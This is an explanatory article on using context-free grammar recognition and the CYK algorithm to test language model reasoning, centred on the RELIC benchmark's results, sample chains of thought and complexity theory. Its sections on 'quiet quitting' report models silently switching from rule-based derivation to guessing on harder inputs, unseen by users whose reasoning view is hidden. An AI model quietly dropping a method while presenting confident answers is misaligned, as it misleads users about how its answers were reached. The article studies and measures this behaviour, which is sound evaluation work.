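# Grammar Recognition and Other Checkable Tasks as Tests of Language Model Reasoning

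## Context-free grammars and why their answers can be checked

Grammar recognition is the task of deciding whether a given set of rewriting rules can produce a given string of symbols. It is an old problem in computer science, and every compiler solves some version of it. Researchers now also use it to test how language models reason. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and recent ones write out intermediate steps before answering hard questions. Grammar recognition suits this purpose because a short conventional program can compute the right answer to every question. Researchers also test models on other tasks with this property, including simulating a simple machine step by step, solving puzzles with fixed rules and multiplying long numbers.

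Many of the tasks people give to language models lack this property. If a user supplies a grammar book for a language with a few hundred speakers and asks for a translation into it, no answer key exists, and hardly anyone can grade the result. In other cases the final answer is easy enough to judge, but the user cannot see how the model reached it. Some developers withhold the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. Petty, Hu and colleagues point out in *RELIC* (2026) that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, two models from 2025, return the answer, perhaps a summary of the reasoning, and a count of reasoning tokens (the small units of text that make up the chain of thought). A user cannot tell from these whether the model followed a sound method or guessed.

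One response is to have another model grade the answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes such evaluators, which developers build from human preferences, expert annotations or written criteria. They can grade a prose proof, which has no single correct text to compare it with, but their standards are limited by the data and criteria that people supply. The paper contrasts them with deterministic checks that need little computation, which work for short-answer mathematics, executable code and constraint puzzles, and places tasks that allow partial checking in between. The kind of check can vary within a subject, since a mathematics problem with a numerical answer can be checked deterministically while a prose proof may need a model to judge it.

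### Proxy tasks

Another response is to study a proxy, a checkable task that stands in for one that nobody can check. Petty and colleagues propose grammar recognition as a "formal analogue" of following instructions and of translating a language using a description of it, because all three require a model to look up scattered pieces of information in the prompt, where one piece determines which to look up next, combine them into candidate solutions, and search among the candidates. If a model stops doing this properly once a grammar reaches a certain size, it may do the same with a long set of instructions, where nobody would notice.

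This inference assumes that the shared operations account for much of the difficulty in both tasks, that failures on the proxy come from those operations rather than from an odd format, and that a model puts about as much effort into an artificial problem as into a real one. Any of these assumptions could be false. A translator must choose words by their meaning, which grammar recognition does not test, so a perfect score on the proxy would not show that a model translates well. A model's training data may also contain many ordinary instructions but very few lists of rules over symbols such as "NT97", in which case the model could do worse on the proxy than on the target.

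Petty and colleagues addressed the worry about format by comparing recognition with four general benchmarks, two of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU Pro and GPQA Diamond) and two of instruction following (IFEval and IFEvalCode). The models, all from spring 2025 or earlier, ranged from Google's small Gemma 3 to o3. Those that could handle longer strings generally scored higher on the four benchmarks as well. This is fairly weak support for the proxy, because stronger models tend to beat weaker ones on almost any benchmark. A correlation across a handful of models of very different strength would probably appear even if the tasks had little specific in common. Stronger evidence would be two models of similar general ability that differ on recognition and differ in the same direction on the target task.

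Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?*, were the first to propose recognition of formal languages as a model of instruction following. They used regular expressions, which are compact patterns such as `(ab)*`, which matches any number of repetitions of "ab", including none. The expression represents the instruction, and deciding whether a string matches it represents carrying the instruction out. English instructions are too complex and too vague for an experimenter to tell which of their properties makes them hard. A regular expression has only one meaning, and a program can quickly decide whether any given string matches it.

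The model was ByT5-Large, with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 1,000 expressions with 20 strings each, then tested it on expressions it had not seen. It answered 97.1% of cases correctly on average. They then built a harder set based on what its errors had in common. The expressions in this set match many strings and require counting in cycles (such as tracking whether a number is odd or even), and the strings require more bookkeeping. After training on the harder set, the model still averaged 88.9%, compared with 50% for random answers. But it reached 90% accuracy on only 65.6% of the test expressions, and it judged every tested string correctly for only 15.2% of them. These results are from a small model of 2022 that needed training for the task. GPT-3, which received only examples in its prompt, did no better than random guessing. Petty and colleagues did not repeat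 the test with newer models. They tested general-purpose models on a richer class of languages, the context-free languages.

### Grammars and derivations

A context-free grammar is a set of rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a sequence of symbols. Terminal symbols make up the finished strings. Nonterminal symbols are placeholders that the rules expand, and one of them, usually written S, is the start symbol. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a grammar by its nonterminals N, terminals Σ, rules R and start symbol S. Every rule has the form A → β, where A is a single nonterminal and β is a string of terminals and nonterminals. The grammar is called "context-free" because the left side of each rule is a single symbol, so a rule for A applies wherever A occurs, regardless of the symbols next to it.

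The following grammar has four nonterminals (S, T, A and B), two terminals (a and b) and five rules:

```
S -> A T
S -> A B
T -> S B
A -> 'a'
B -> 'b'
```

A derivation is the sequence of rule applications that leads from the start symbol to a finished string. For "aabb" it can run like this:

S ⇒ A T ⇒ a T ⇒ a S B ⇒ a A B B ⇒ a a B B ⇒ a a b B ⇒ a a b b

A parse tree shows the same derivation as a diagram, with S at the root, the symbols of the string at the leaves, and one branching for each rule applied. The language of the grammar is the set of all strings that have a derivation. Here, each string is one or more a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". Replacing a with an opening bracket and b with a closing one gives nested brackets, as in arithmetic and program code. No regular expression describes this language, because matching the two halves requires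 a count that can grow without limit. However, every regular language has a context-free grammar, as Moore (2019) explains in *Automata, languages, and grammars*.

The five rules are in Chomsky normal form: the right-hand side of each is either two nonterminals or one terminal. (Some textbooks, though not Jurafsky and Martin's, also forbid the start symbol on the right-hand side, which would rule out T → S B.) Any context-free grammar has an equivalent in this form, apart from a special provision for the empty string. In this form, any string of two or more symbols that a nonterminal generates must split into two shorter pieces, one generated by each symbol on the right-hand side of one of that nonterminal's rules.

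### The CYK algorithm on two strings

The standard recognition algorithm, called CYK or CKY after Cocke, Younger and Kasami, relies on this splitting. Trying every possible tree is impractical for long strings, because four symbols can be split repeatedly into pairs of pieces in only 5 ways, but fifty symbols can be split in about 5 × 10²⁶ ways. CYK instead works out which nonterminals can generate each stretch of the string, or span, and records them in a table so that it processes each span only once. It starts with single symbols and proceeds to longer spans. For each longer span, it tries every split point and looks up the entries for the two pieces. If a nonterminal from the first entry followed by one from the second forms the right-hand side of a rule, CYK adds the symbol on the rule's left to the longer span's entry. The grammar generates the string if S is in the entry for the whole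 string.

The table below gives all the steps for "aabb" and "abab". A dot marks the split point, and a dash means no nonterminal generates that piece.

| Positions | "aabb": pairs tried | Entry | "abab": pairs tried | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | A | a | A |
| 2 | a | A | b | B |
| 3 | b | B | a | A |
| 4 | b | B | b | B |
| 1–2 | a·a: A A | – | a·b: A B | S |
| 2–3 | a·b: A B | S | b·a: B A | – |
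| 3–4 | b·b: B B | – | a·b: A B | S |
| 1–3 | a·ab: A S; aa·b: – B | – | a·ba: A –; ab·a: S A | – |
| 2–4 | a·bb: A –; ab·b: S B | T | b·ab: B S; ba·b: – B | – |
| 1–4 | a·abb: A T; aa·bb: – –; aab·b: – B | S | a·bab: A –; ab·ab: S S; aba·b: – B | – |

In "aabb", the only adjacent pair that fits a rule is the "ab" in the middle, which gives S by the rule S → A B. Among the three-symbol spans, "aab" gives nothing, since no rule has A S on its right-hand side. The span "abb" splits into "ab" and "b", which give S and B, so the rule T → S B puts T in the table. Splitting the whole string after the first symbol gives A and T, so the rule S → A T gives S and the algorithm accepts.

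In the string "abab", two spans of length two yield S, where "aabb" had only one. Both spans of length three are empty, because no rule combines S with a following A or B with a following S. The whole string splits evenly into S and S, but no rule has that pair either, so the last entry stays empty and the algorithm rejects the string. Since "abab" has an even length and as many a's as b's, anyone who only counted letters would wrongly accept it.

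The two answers also require different justifications. A derivation is enough to show that the grammar generates "aabb". It has seven steps (2n − 1 for a string of length n when the grammar is in this form), and a reader can check each one against the rules. Showing that the grammar does not generate "abab" requires ruling out every derivation. A completed table does this, as would a proof of some general fact about the grammar, but a few failed attempts at a derivation do not. Here, a rule-based strategy means trying to supply either a full derivation or a proof that none exists. Guessing means answering from surface features, such as the length of the string, without either.

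### Counting the work

The number of steps has an exact formula. In a string of length n there are n + 1 gaps, counting the two ends. Choosing a span and a split point within it amounts to choosing three different gaps: where the span starts, where it splits and where it ends. The number of ways to do so is

(n + 1) · n · (n − 1) / 6

which is 10 for n = 4, as in the table above (three splits for the spans of two, four for the spans of three, and three for the whole string). For n = 10 it is 165, and for n = 50 it is 20,825. Doubling the length multiplies the work by about eight.

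At each of these points, the algorithm compares the pair of entries with the rules that have two symbols on the right. The example grammar has three such rules, so "aabb" takes at most 30 comparisons. With 500 such rules and a string of 50 symbols, the maximum is about 10.4 million. In general, the maximum grows with the size of the grammar times the cube of the string's length. A computer can make ten million comparisons quickly, but a model that had to write each one out would need far more text than an ordinary answer contains. The model could skip many of them, because a pair with an empty entry can't match a rule.

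The cubic-time method works for every grammar, but particular grammars can be much easier. The example grammar generates a's followed by equally many b's, so a single pass that checks the order and compares the two counts can decide any string. This shortcut is valid once someone has shown that the description of the grammar is correct. A grammar with hundreds of randomly chosen rules seldom has such a simple description. Petty and colleagues say that a large improvement on the standard algorithms is unlikely for grammars in general.

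### What checkable tasks offer

The most obvious advantage is exact labels. A program produces the correct answers (the ground truth), so there are no disputed cases or annotator mistakes. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) describes a family of tasks in general terms as a generator, which produces instances, and a validator (more commonly called a verifier), which determines with certainty whether an answer is correct. Finlayson and colleagues point out that because the labels contain no noise, the best attainable score is 100%, and any shortfall is due to the model.

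Even with exact labels, some scores are hard to interpret. Recognition is a yes-or-no question, so a coin flip is right half the time, and the meaningful range of accuracy runs from 50% to 100%. This range applies only if the scoring gives equal weight to strings inside and outside the language. If 90 out of 100 strings lie outside the language, a model that always answers "no" gets 90% right. Class-balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on each kind of string, gives the same model 50%, which is chance level. The label also covers only the final answer, so a model can be marked correct when its reasoning is wrong. For example, a model might correctly reject "abab" because it begins and ends with different letters, but that reason is invalid because "aabb" does too and is in the language.

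Researchers can also raise the difficulty by adding rules or lengthening the string, and checking the answer still takes little computation. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) defines a task as auto-verifiable if a program can check the steps and score the result in time that grows only polynomially with the input, even where finding a good solution is hard. It also adds a parameter that enlarges the problem, so researchers can look for the point at which a model's performance breaks down instead of recording one score on a fixed set of questions. Size is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though. Under the example grammar every string must begin with a, so a string of fifty symbols that begins with b is easier to reject than "abab". An experiment with many negative examples that are this easy to reject will overstate what a model can do.

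A third attraction is the endless supply of new instances. Published test questions tend to end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Petty and colleagues prove that there are at least 2 to the power n³ + nt − 2n different grammars in Chomsky normal form with n nonterminals and t terminals. With five of each, that is 2¹⁴⁰, or about 10⁴², not counting the choice of string. A freshly generated grammar is therefore almost certainly new to the model. Textbooks and websites do explain CYK at length, so success shows at most that a model can apply a familiar method to an unfamiliar case, as Petty and colleagues acknowledge. That is hardly a drawback here, because the aim is to test whether models carry out a procedure they can describe, and for that they need to know the procedure.

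Finally, we can calculate how many steps the correct method should take, which is almost never possible for ordinary reasoning tasks such as making a legal argument. The step count of CYK follows from the size of the grammar and the length of the string. This matters most when the chain of thought is hidden, because the number of reasoning tokens often remains visible. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) notes that, under standard conjectures, a transformer (the network design behind current language models) of fixed depth cannot recognise context-free languages in general without additional room for computation. A chain of thought provides such room. If the chain of thought does not get longer as the strings do, there is reason to suspect that the model has stopped following the general method.

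## RELIC: recognising strings under 200 random grammars

Petty and colleagues built RELIC, short for Recognition of Languages In-Context, to test models on grammars they have never seen. Each prompt contains a whole grammar and one string, and the model has to answer yes or no on whether the grammar generates the string. A preprint appeared in June 2025, and *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published a revised version in July 2026. The revision has the same accuracy figures but uses a different method to classify the models' strategies.

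### Making the grammars and strings

A program creates each grammar based on how many terminals, nonterminals, lexical rules and nonlexical rules it should have. A lexical rule replaces a nonterminal with a terminal, as in NT97 → 't75'. A nonlexical rule replaces a nonterminal with two others, as in S → NT97 NT1. The program picks at random from all possible rules, except that the start symbol S gets only nonlexical rules and never appears on the right-hand side. Every grammar is therefore in Chomsky normal form, and every string it generates has at least two symbols.

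Many rules chosen this way are useless. If NT7 has no rules of its own, the rule NT4 → NT7 NT2 can never lead to a finished string. If NT9 appears in no other rule, the rule NT9 → 't12' can never be used. The program removes such rules. The remaining grammar can be smaller than the four requested numbers specify, so the researchers measure its size after this step.

RELIC generated about 1,000 grammars with fewer than 500 each of terminals, nonterminals, lexical rules and nonlexical rules, and kept the 200 in which these four numbers were least correlated with each other. If grammars with many rules also had many terminals, it would be unclear which made them hard. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every terminal needs at least one lexical rule. The correlation was 0.54 between terminals and lexical rules, 0.31 between nonterminals and nonlexical rules, and close to zero for the other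 pairs. The resulting benchmark is called RELIC-500.

For each grammar, the researchers aimed for ten positive strings (ones the grammar generates) and ten negative strings at every length from 1 to 50, 1,000 in all. To make a positive string, the program starts from S and keeps applying rules, choosing with equal probability among the rules for each nonterminal. Some grammars cannot produce ten different strings of every length, so they have fewer positive strings at some lengths, but most grammars have more than 90% of the planned total. To make a negative string, the program picks terminals at random and discards the result if the grammar generates it.

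Random negative strings are often easy to reject. For example, under the five-rule grammar for a's followed by equally many b's, a model can reject any string that begins with b. A small change to a positive string can produce a harder negative one, such as "abab", made by swapping the middle letters of "aabb". Petty and colleagues wrote code to generate such near misses but did not use it, because the models already did badly on the random strings. Large random grammars may offer fewer shortcuts than this small one, but the scores below still come from the easier test, which uses random negative strings.

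These grammars almost certainly did not appear in the models' training data, because so many are possible. The lower bound given earlier, 2 to the power n³ + nt − 2n for n nonterminals and t terminals, starts from a base grammar of 2n rules: S → NTᵢ NT₁ and NTᵢ → 't1' for every nonterminal NTᵢ. Each nonterminal is reachable from S and leads to a terminal, so trimming would remove nothing, and adding more rules cannot change that. At least n³ + nt − 2n possible rules lie outside the base, and each can be included or left out. This count includes grammars with far more rules than the benchmark allows, but with 100 nonterminals there are over a million possible nonlexical rules, and more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose just 300 of them.

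That argument applies to newly generated grammars. The 200 grammars of RELIC-500 went online in 2025, so later models may have trained on them. Anyone testing a later model would do better to generate new ones.

The prompt describes the task in a few sentences, lists all the rules and gives the string. It allows any reasoning strategy and asks the model to end its response with "Yes" or "No". It contains no solved examples, because a model could use them to learn statistical differences between positive and negative strings and ignore the grammar. A program searches the response for the answer and records "unknown" if it finds none.

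### Accuracy of the eight models

Five of the eight models came from OpenAI: three sizes of GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o4-mini and o3. Testing these between 14 April and 1 May 2025 cost about $15,000. The other three were small open-weight models that ran on the researchers' own hardware: Google's Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. To save money and computing time, the researchers gave o3 and the open-weight models at most two strings of each kind per length instead of ten.

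| Model | Class-balanced accuracy (%) | Macro F1 (%) | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 1.1 | none |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 63.4 ± 1.9 | 57.5 ± 1.3 | none |
| o4-mini | 59.2 ± 3.5 | 58.1 ± 1.0 | none |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 54.1 ± 3.0 | 44.4 ± 0.7 | none |
| gpt-4.1 | 53.9 ± 4.5 | 48.5 ± 0.9 | none |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8 ± 2.3 | 30.9 ± 0.3 | 4,096 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7 ± 2.1 | 34.3 ± 0.7 | 4,096 |
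| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 47.9 ± 3.3 | 29.6 ± 0.3 | 2,048 |

Random guessing would score 50% in the accuracy column, and the margins are standard errors. A model that reliably solved 41% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would match o3's score, while one that solved 27% would match gpt-4.1-mini's. These averages depend heavily on the benchmark's mix of grammar sizes and string lengths. A version limited to strings of at most ten symbols would have given higher scores, so how accuracy changes with difficulty is more informative than the ranking.

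Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for "yes" answers and one for "no" answers. Each score combines precision, which is how often the model is right when it gives that answer, with recall, which is how often the model gives that answer when it is the right one. A model that always gave the same answer on a balanced test would score 50% on accuracy but 33% on macro F1. The open models all have macro F1 scores close to 33%.

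gpt-4.1-mini ranks second in accuracy, but its lead of about four points over o4-mini is within the margins of error, and o4-mini scores slightly higher on macro F1.

#### Biases towards one answer

Most of the models favoured one answer. The two smaller GPT-4.1 models did much better on positive strings than on negative ones, because they answered "yes" more often as strings got longer. At 50 symbols, they answered "yes" to nearly every string, so they scored close to 100% on positive strings and close to 0% on negative ones, which averages out to chance. The full-size gpt-4.1 answered "no" to most strings of every length. Both o4-mini and o3 also did better on negative strings.

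Without class balancing, gpt-4.1 would look like one of the best models if most of the test strings were negative, and so would gpt-4.1-nano if most were long and positive.

#### Larger grammars and longer strings

Accuracy fell as grammars grew, and the number of nonlexical rules predicted the fall better than the other three measures of size. The relationship was roughly logarithmic, so going from 10 rules to 100 lowered accuracy about as much as going from 50 to 500. In the paper's regression, a tenfold increase in nonlexical rules was associated with a drop of roughly 25 points in o3's accuracy. Some models did well on the smallest grammars, but all eight were at or below chance near 500 nonlexical rules.

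String length had a similar effect. The drop was steepest somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. Length also had a larger effect when the grammar was large, as the step count for the CYK algorithm would suggest.

But these two measures leave a lot unexplained. Grammars of similar size varied widely in difficulty, especially for the better models. The researchers grouped the grammars by size and compared the models' difficulty rankings within each group. Most models had trouble with the same grammars and the same strings. The rankings for gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-4.1-mini were similar to each other but less similar to the rest, probably because both models tend to answer "yes". Some property of the grammars other than size therefore seems to affect difficulty, but the experiment does not identify it.

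#### The limits on the open models

The low scores of the open models should also be read with caution, because the researchers capped the length of their responses. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, a model has about 12 tokens for each of the 165 split points in a string of ten symbols. At 50 symbols, there are far more split points than tokens under either limit, so none of these models could have written out the full method for a string that long, however capable it was.

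In the preprint's appendix, Petty and colleagues report that the DeepSeek model nearly always reached its output limit, while the Gemma models usually stopped well short of theirs. They also found that unfinished responses were more accurate than finished ones, and concluded that a higher limit would probably not help. That inference is weak because the program that extracts answers looks for words such as "No", which an unfinished chain of thought may contain by accident. The researchers suspect that this happened often with the DeepSeek model. Its score of 47.9% is therefore a poor guide to what it could do with a higher limit, but the Gemma scores are easier to trust.

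### Four chains of thought

Six of the eight models returned their full working, and the researchers published one successful example and three failures. The success is gpt-4.1-mini's response to the string "t30 t24 t24 t23 t4", under a grammar with only seven nonterminals. The grammar's only rule for S is S → NT5 NT2, so NT5 has to generate the first part of the string and NT2 the rest. The response goes through the four possible split points in order.

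NT5 can become one of four terminals (t13, t18, t23 or t25), or it can become NT0 followed by another NT5. If the first part is "t30" alone, it fails, because t30 is not one of the four. The parts "t30 t24" and "t30 t24 t24" fail as well, because both end in t24, which is not one of the four either. The last split leaves "t30 t24 t24 t23" for NT5 and "t4" for NT2, and it works:

```
S ⇒ NT5 NT2
  ⇒ NT0 NT5 NT2
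  ⇒ t30 NT5 NT2
  ⇒ t30 NT0 NT5 NT2
  ⇒ t30 t24 NT5 NT2
  ⇒ t30 t24 NT0 NT5 NT2
  ⇒ t30 t24 t24 NT5 NT2
  ⇒ t30 t24 t24 t23 NT2
  ⇒ t30 t24 t24 t23 t4
```

These nine rule applications are the right number for five symbols, and the response then answers "Yes". This is a real derivation, and a reader can check every line. The search for it could have been more efficient. Everything NT5 generates must end in one of its four terminals, and t23 is the only one of them in the string, so the split had to come right after t23. The response instead works through the three failing splits first, repeating itself along the way. This adds little text with one rule for S and five symbols, but the same approach would produce an unmanageable amount with dozens of rules for each nonterminal and thirty symbols.

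All three failures come from the DeepSeek model. The first concerns a long positive string that begins "t75 t104". The response starts with a reasonable plan to break the string down according to the rules. It then drifts into counting the symbols, gets 41 (there are 46), and discusses what shape a tree with 41 leaves would have. When it returns to the grammar, it correctly finds that S can become NT97 NT1 and that NT97 can become t75. It also finds the rule NT1 → 't1', concludes that the second symbol must be t1, and answers "No" because that symbol is t104.

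The response mistakenly treats one rule for NT1 as the only one. NT1 may also expand into two further nonterminals, and so may NT97. If the argument were valid, the rule S → NT97 NT1 could only produce strings of two symbols. The response does mention that NT1 might expand further, but rejects this by citing the rule NT1 → 't1' again. The model described a suitable method but failed to carry it out, partly because it made a wrong inference and partly because it kept switching away from it.

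In the second failure, the string is the single symbol t136. No RELIC grammar generates a one-symbol string, so the correct answer is "No", as the rules for S alone show. The response instead describes "links" from t136 to t39 and t6, and from those to further terminals, as if the grammar were a map of connections between symbols. It concludes that t136 is a valid node in this map and answers "Yes".

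The third response gets the right answer for an invalid reason, and the scoring counts it as correct. The grammar does not generate the string. The response describes the task as checking whether the string contains t27, compares all 22 symbols with t27, finds no match, and answers "No". But t27 does not occur anywhere in the grammar, so its absence from the string is irrelevant, and its presence would have been a reason to reject the string.

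The second and third responses involve the same grammar, which has well over a hundred terminals, and both misstate the question at the start. That is a different problem from abandoning a method halfway. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate kinds of error and did not count how often each kind occurs. We also can't infer why o3 failed from three responses by a small model with a tight token limit.

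Such readings may also be wrong because a chain of thought does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Petty and colleagues think the risk is low here because unfaithful reasoning has appeared mostly where the prompt or the training pushed a model towards a particular answer, and their prompt contains no examples or hints that could do so.

### From derivations to guesses

A handful of examples cannot show how strategies change with difficulty, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 classify a large sample of responses from the three GPT-4.1 models, which could solve easy cases and showed their working. GPT-5 had to separate rule-based responses from guesses, which the paper calls heuristic. A response that used any guesswork in reaching its conclusion could not count as rule-based. As an example of a guess, the instructions gave the argument that a long string is probably in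 the language. Another category covered responses that wrote out a program or pseudocode.

For all three models, the share of rule-based responses peaked at very short strings, then fell quickly as the models switched to guessing. In the preprint, where o4-mini classified the responses, Petty and colleagues put the change at about ten symbols or fewer. The two larger models used rules more often than gpt-4.1-nano did. Response length also peaked and declined at around the same point, which matters for models whose working is hidden. The researchers call this pattern "quiet quitting" because a user who saw only the final answers would not know that the method had changed.

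The reliability of this result depends on the classifier. Some of the paper's authors labelled 62 responses by hand, spread evenly over short, medium and long strings and over positive and negative ones. GPT-5 agreed with the majority label 83% of the time, and o4-mini 68%. With only 62 responses, the 83% figure has a margin of error of about nine points.

Errors at that rate could not alone produce such a large shift unless they were much more common for long strings than for short ones. The paper gives only the overall agreement, so a reader can't rule this out entirely. In the preprint's smaller check, o4-mini's labels differed from the human majority on 6 of 20 responses, and in all six it gave the label "heuristic" where people had chosen "rule-based". A bias of that kind would make guessing look more common than it is. The researchers mention a possible error in the opposite direction,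 because some responses that GPT-5 labelled rule-based probably contain mistakes that invalidate the argument, and nobody checked the individual steps on a large scale.

Accuracy fell as the models stopped using the rules, but the paper does not report how accurate the rule-based responses were compared with the guesses, so it is unclear whether one caused the other. A model that kept applying the rules for twenty symbols might have made so many mistakes that it did no better than guessing. The comparison between models also doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since gpt-4.1 used rules more often than gpt-4.1-nano but had practically the same balanced accuracy.

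One possible reason is that a valid "no" takes more work than a valid "yes". A model that answers "no" after trying a few derivations without success will reject most long strings, including many that the grammar generates. That would fit gpt-4.1's strong preference for "no", although the researchers did not test this explanation. The two smaller models' "yes" answers on long strings look more like the length-based guess in the classifier's instructions.

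Giving up the full method is understandable with 500 nonlexical rules and a string of 50 symbols, because no model could write out the millions of comparisons the method may need. The prompt also did not forbid guessing. The early decline is harder to excuse, because with ten symbols and a small grammar the complete table would fit in an ordinary response. The published curves average over grammars of all sizes, so they do not show how long the models kept to the rules when the grammar was small. Breaking the results down by both grammar size and string length would help separate cases where the method was infeasible from cases where a model dropped it too soon.

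### Training on the answers

Small models might fail simply because they don't understand the prompt. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the two Gemma models on part of RELIC-500. They used data from 100 grammars, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Each training example was the usual prompt followed by the correct answer. They trained each model for five passes through the data and repeated the procedure five times with different random seeds. Neither model's accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount.

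Petty and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding the task was not the main problem. That seems reasonable, since hundreds of examples of the right kind of answer should have cleared up any confusion. The result also suggests that the random negative strings did not contain cues these models could easily learn, or training would have raised the scores without parsing.

The experiment cannot show that small models are unable to learn recognition, because the training examples contained only answers, with no derivations. They taught the models to reply at once, without the intermediate steps that a transformer probably needs for this task. The researchers suggest training on full derivations or exhaustive searches instead.

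The amount of data may matter too. Finlayson and colleagues trained a model of similar size on bare answers, and it did well on regular expressions it had not seen. Regular languages are simpler than context-free ones, but that experiment also used ten times as many languages. A small model can evidently learn some kinds of recognition from answers alone, and the Gemma result does not establish the limits of what it can learn this way.

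### Tests of newer models

No run of RELIC itself on GPT-5 or any later model has turned up, although one may exist. The accuracy figures therefore describe models from the first months of 2025. The analysis of the task still holds, including the growth in the number of steps, but accuracy may collapse at very different string lengths and grammar sizes for current models.

The closest variant is a task in *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025), a collection of automatically generated problems for training and testing models. The model gets a random grammar and a string and has to decide whether the string has exactly one parse tree, several, or none. This is more demanding than RELIC's task because finding one derivation doesn't show whether there are others. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo tested GPT-5 at low reasoning effort on 200 easy and 200 hard problems per task, then repeated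 the test at medium effort for the expanded version of *Reasoning Core* (2026). They report that all the tasks were challenging for GPT-5 and that most were harder at the higher difficulty setting. Scores for individual tasks appear only in a bar chart, and the test used two levels of difficulty instead of a range of lengths and grammar sizes. The results suggest that parsing random grammars still gave GPT-5 some trouble, but they can't show where accuracy drops or whether the model switched to guessing.

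Two other studies from April 2026 found similar results on related tasks. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) found that GPT-5 translated between invented languages almost perfectly when the grammars were smallest and the sentences shortest, but got worse as either grew. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) reports that every model tested became steeply less accurate as the input got longer.

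*Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing* (Zanzotto, Ranaldi and Satta, 2026) describes a variant that tests the algorithm more directly. Language models had to fill in the CYK table, using four variations of one very simple grammar. Some of the models had more than 20 billion parameters and saw worked examples in the prompt, and smaller Qwen models received extra training. A small network whose structure encodes the steps of CYK outperformed all of them. Because the models must produce the table, they have no choice of strategy, and a shift to guessing like the one seen in RELIC would show up as wrong entries.

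## What token counts reveal about hidden reasoning

Petty and colleagues could not classify the strategies of o3 and o4-mini, whose chains of thought are hidden, so they inferred them from the number of tokens in each response. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A correct general method needs more steps as the string gets longer, and a transformer has to write tokens to carry out those steps.
2. The token counts of o3 and o4-mini rise at first, peak at around 10% of the models' limits, and then fall as the strings get longer.
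3. Past the peak, therefore, the models have stopped applying a correct method.

A comparison with the GPT-4.1 models supports the conclusion. Those models' token counts and share of rule-based responses peak at about the same string length, and the token-count curves for o3 and o4-mini have a similar shape. In the published graphs, token counts appear to peak at 8 symbols for o4-mini, 12 for o3, and between 4 and 8 for the GPT-4.1 models. Petty and colleagues conclude that the two reasoning models "must be" guessing as well.

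The first premise comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. The second is a measurement from April 2025, and no one seems to have published the same measurement for a later model.

### What a transformer can compute before it writes

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A gate can't produce its output until its inputs are ready, so the circuit's depth, the length of the longest path from input to output, measures how long the computation takes when gates run in parallel wherever possible. Three classes of problem matter here, and in all of them the number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the length of the input.

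| Class | Depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | the same for every input length | any number of inputs, and able to count them |
| NC¹ | grows with the logarithm of the input length | two inputs each |
| AC¹ | grows with the logarithm of the input length | any number of inputs |

Each class contains the one above it. Doubling the input length adds a constant number of layers in NC¹ and AC¹, and none in TC⁰.

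A transformer resembles a TC⁰ circuit because it processes all the tokens of a prompt at once through a fixed number of layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming the network's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026), an overview, places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought in the same class.

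Some context-free languages are probably outside TC⁰, such as the set of true formulas built from 1, 0, "and" and "or", which includes "(1 or 0) and 1". Deciding whether such a formula is true is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most theorists believe, no transformer of fixed depth can decide this for formulas of every length without writing intermediate steps.

These results apply to inputs that are "large enough", and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer might easily solve the same problems when the input is small. The theory does not give the length at which the difficulty begins, so it can't rule out that o3 recognises a string of five symbols, or even fifteen, with no written working.

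### Fixed grammars and grammars in the prompt

Recognizing strings from a fixed grammar is a different problem from the one RELIC poses. When the grammar is fixed, only the string varies, and the network's weights can encode the rules. RELIC includes the grammar in the input, so one network has to handle every grammar it receives.

The second problem can be much harder. Merrill and Sabharwal list it as P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Theorists doubt that parallel computation can speed up such problems much. The problem is this hard only if the grammar may contain empty productions, which are rules that replace a nonterminal with nothing. With such rules, a derivation of a short string can pass through an enormous number of nonterminals that later vanish. RELIC's grammars have no empty productions, and deriving a string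 of n symbols always takes 2n − 1 steps. Petty and colleagues place this version of the problem in AC¹ and describe it as at least as hard as anything in NC¹.

The P-completeness result does not apply to RELIC. The weaker result is enough for the argument because it implies that a fixed-depth transformer must write out intermediate steps once the input is large.

### What written steps add

A chain of thought removes the limit on depth, because the model reads each token it has written before producing the next. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. For each step, one token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes on its tape, and the direction it moves. To take the next step, the transformer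 adds up all the earlier moves to find the machine's position, looks up the symbol last written there, and applies the machine's rules.

The length of the chain of thought determines what the model can compute. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can recognise every regular language. If it can grow polynomially, the model can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, including checking whether a string fits any grammar given in the prompt.

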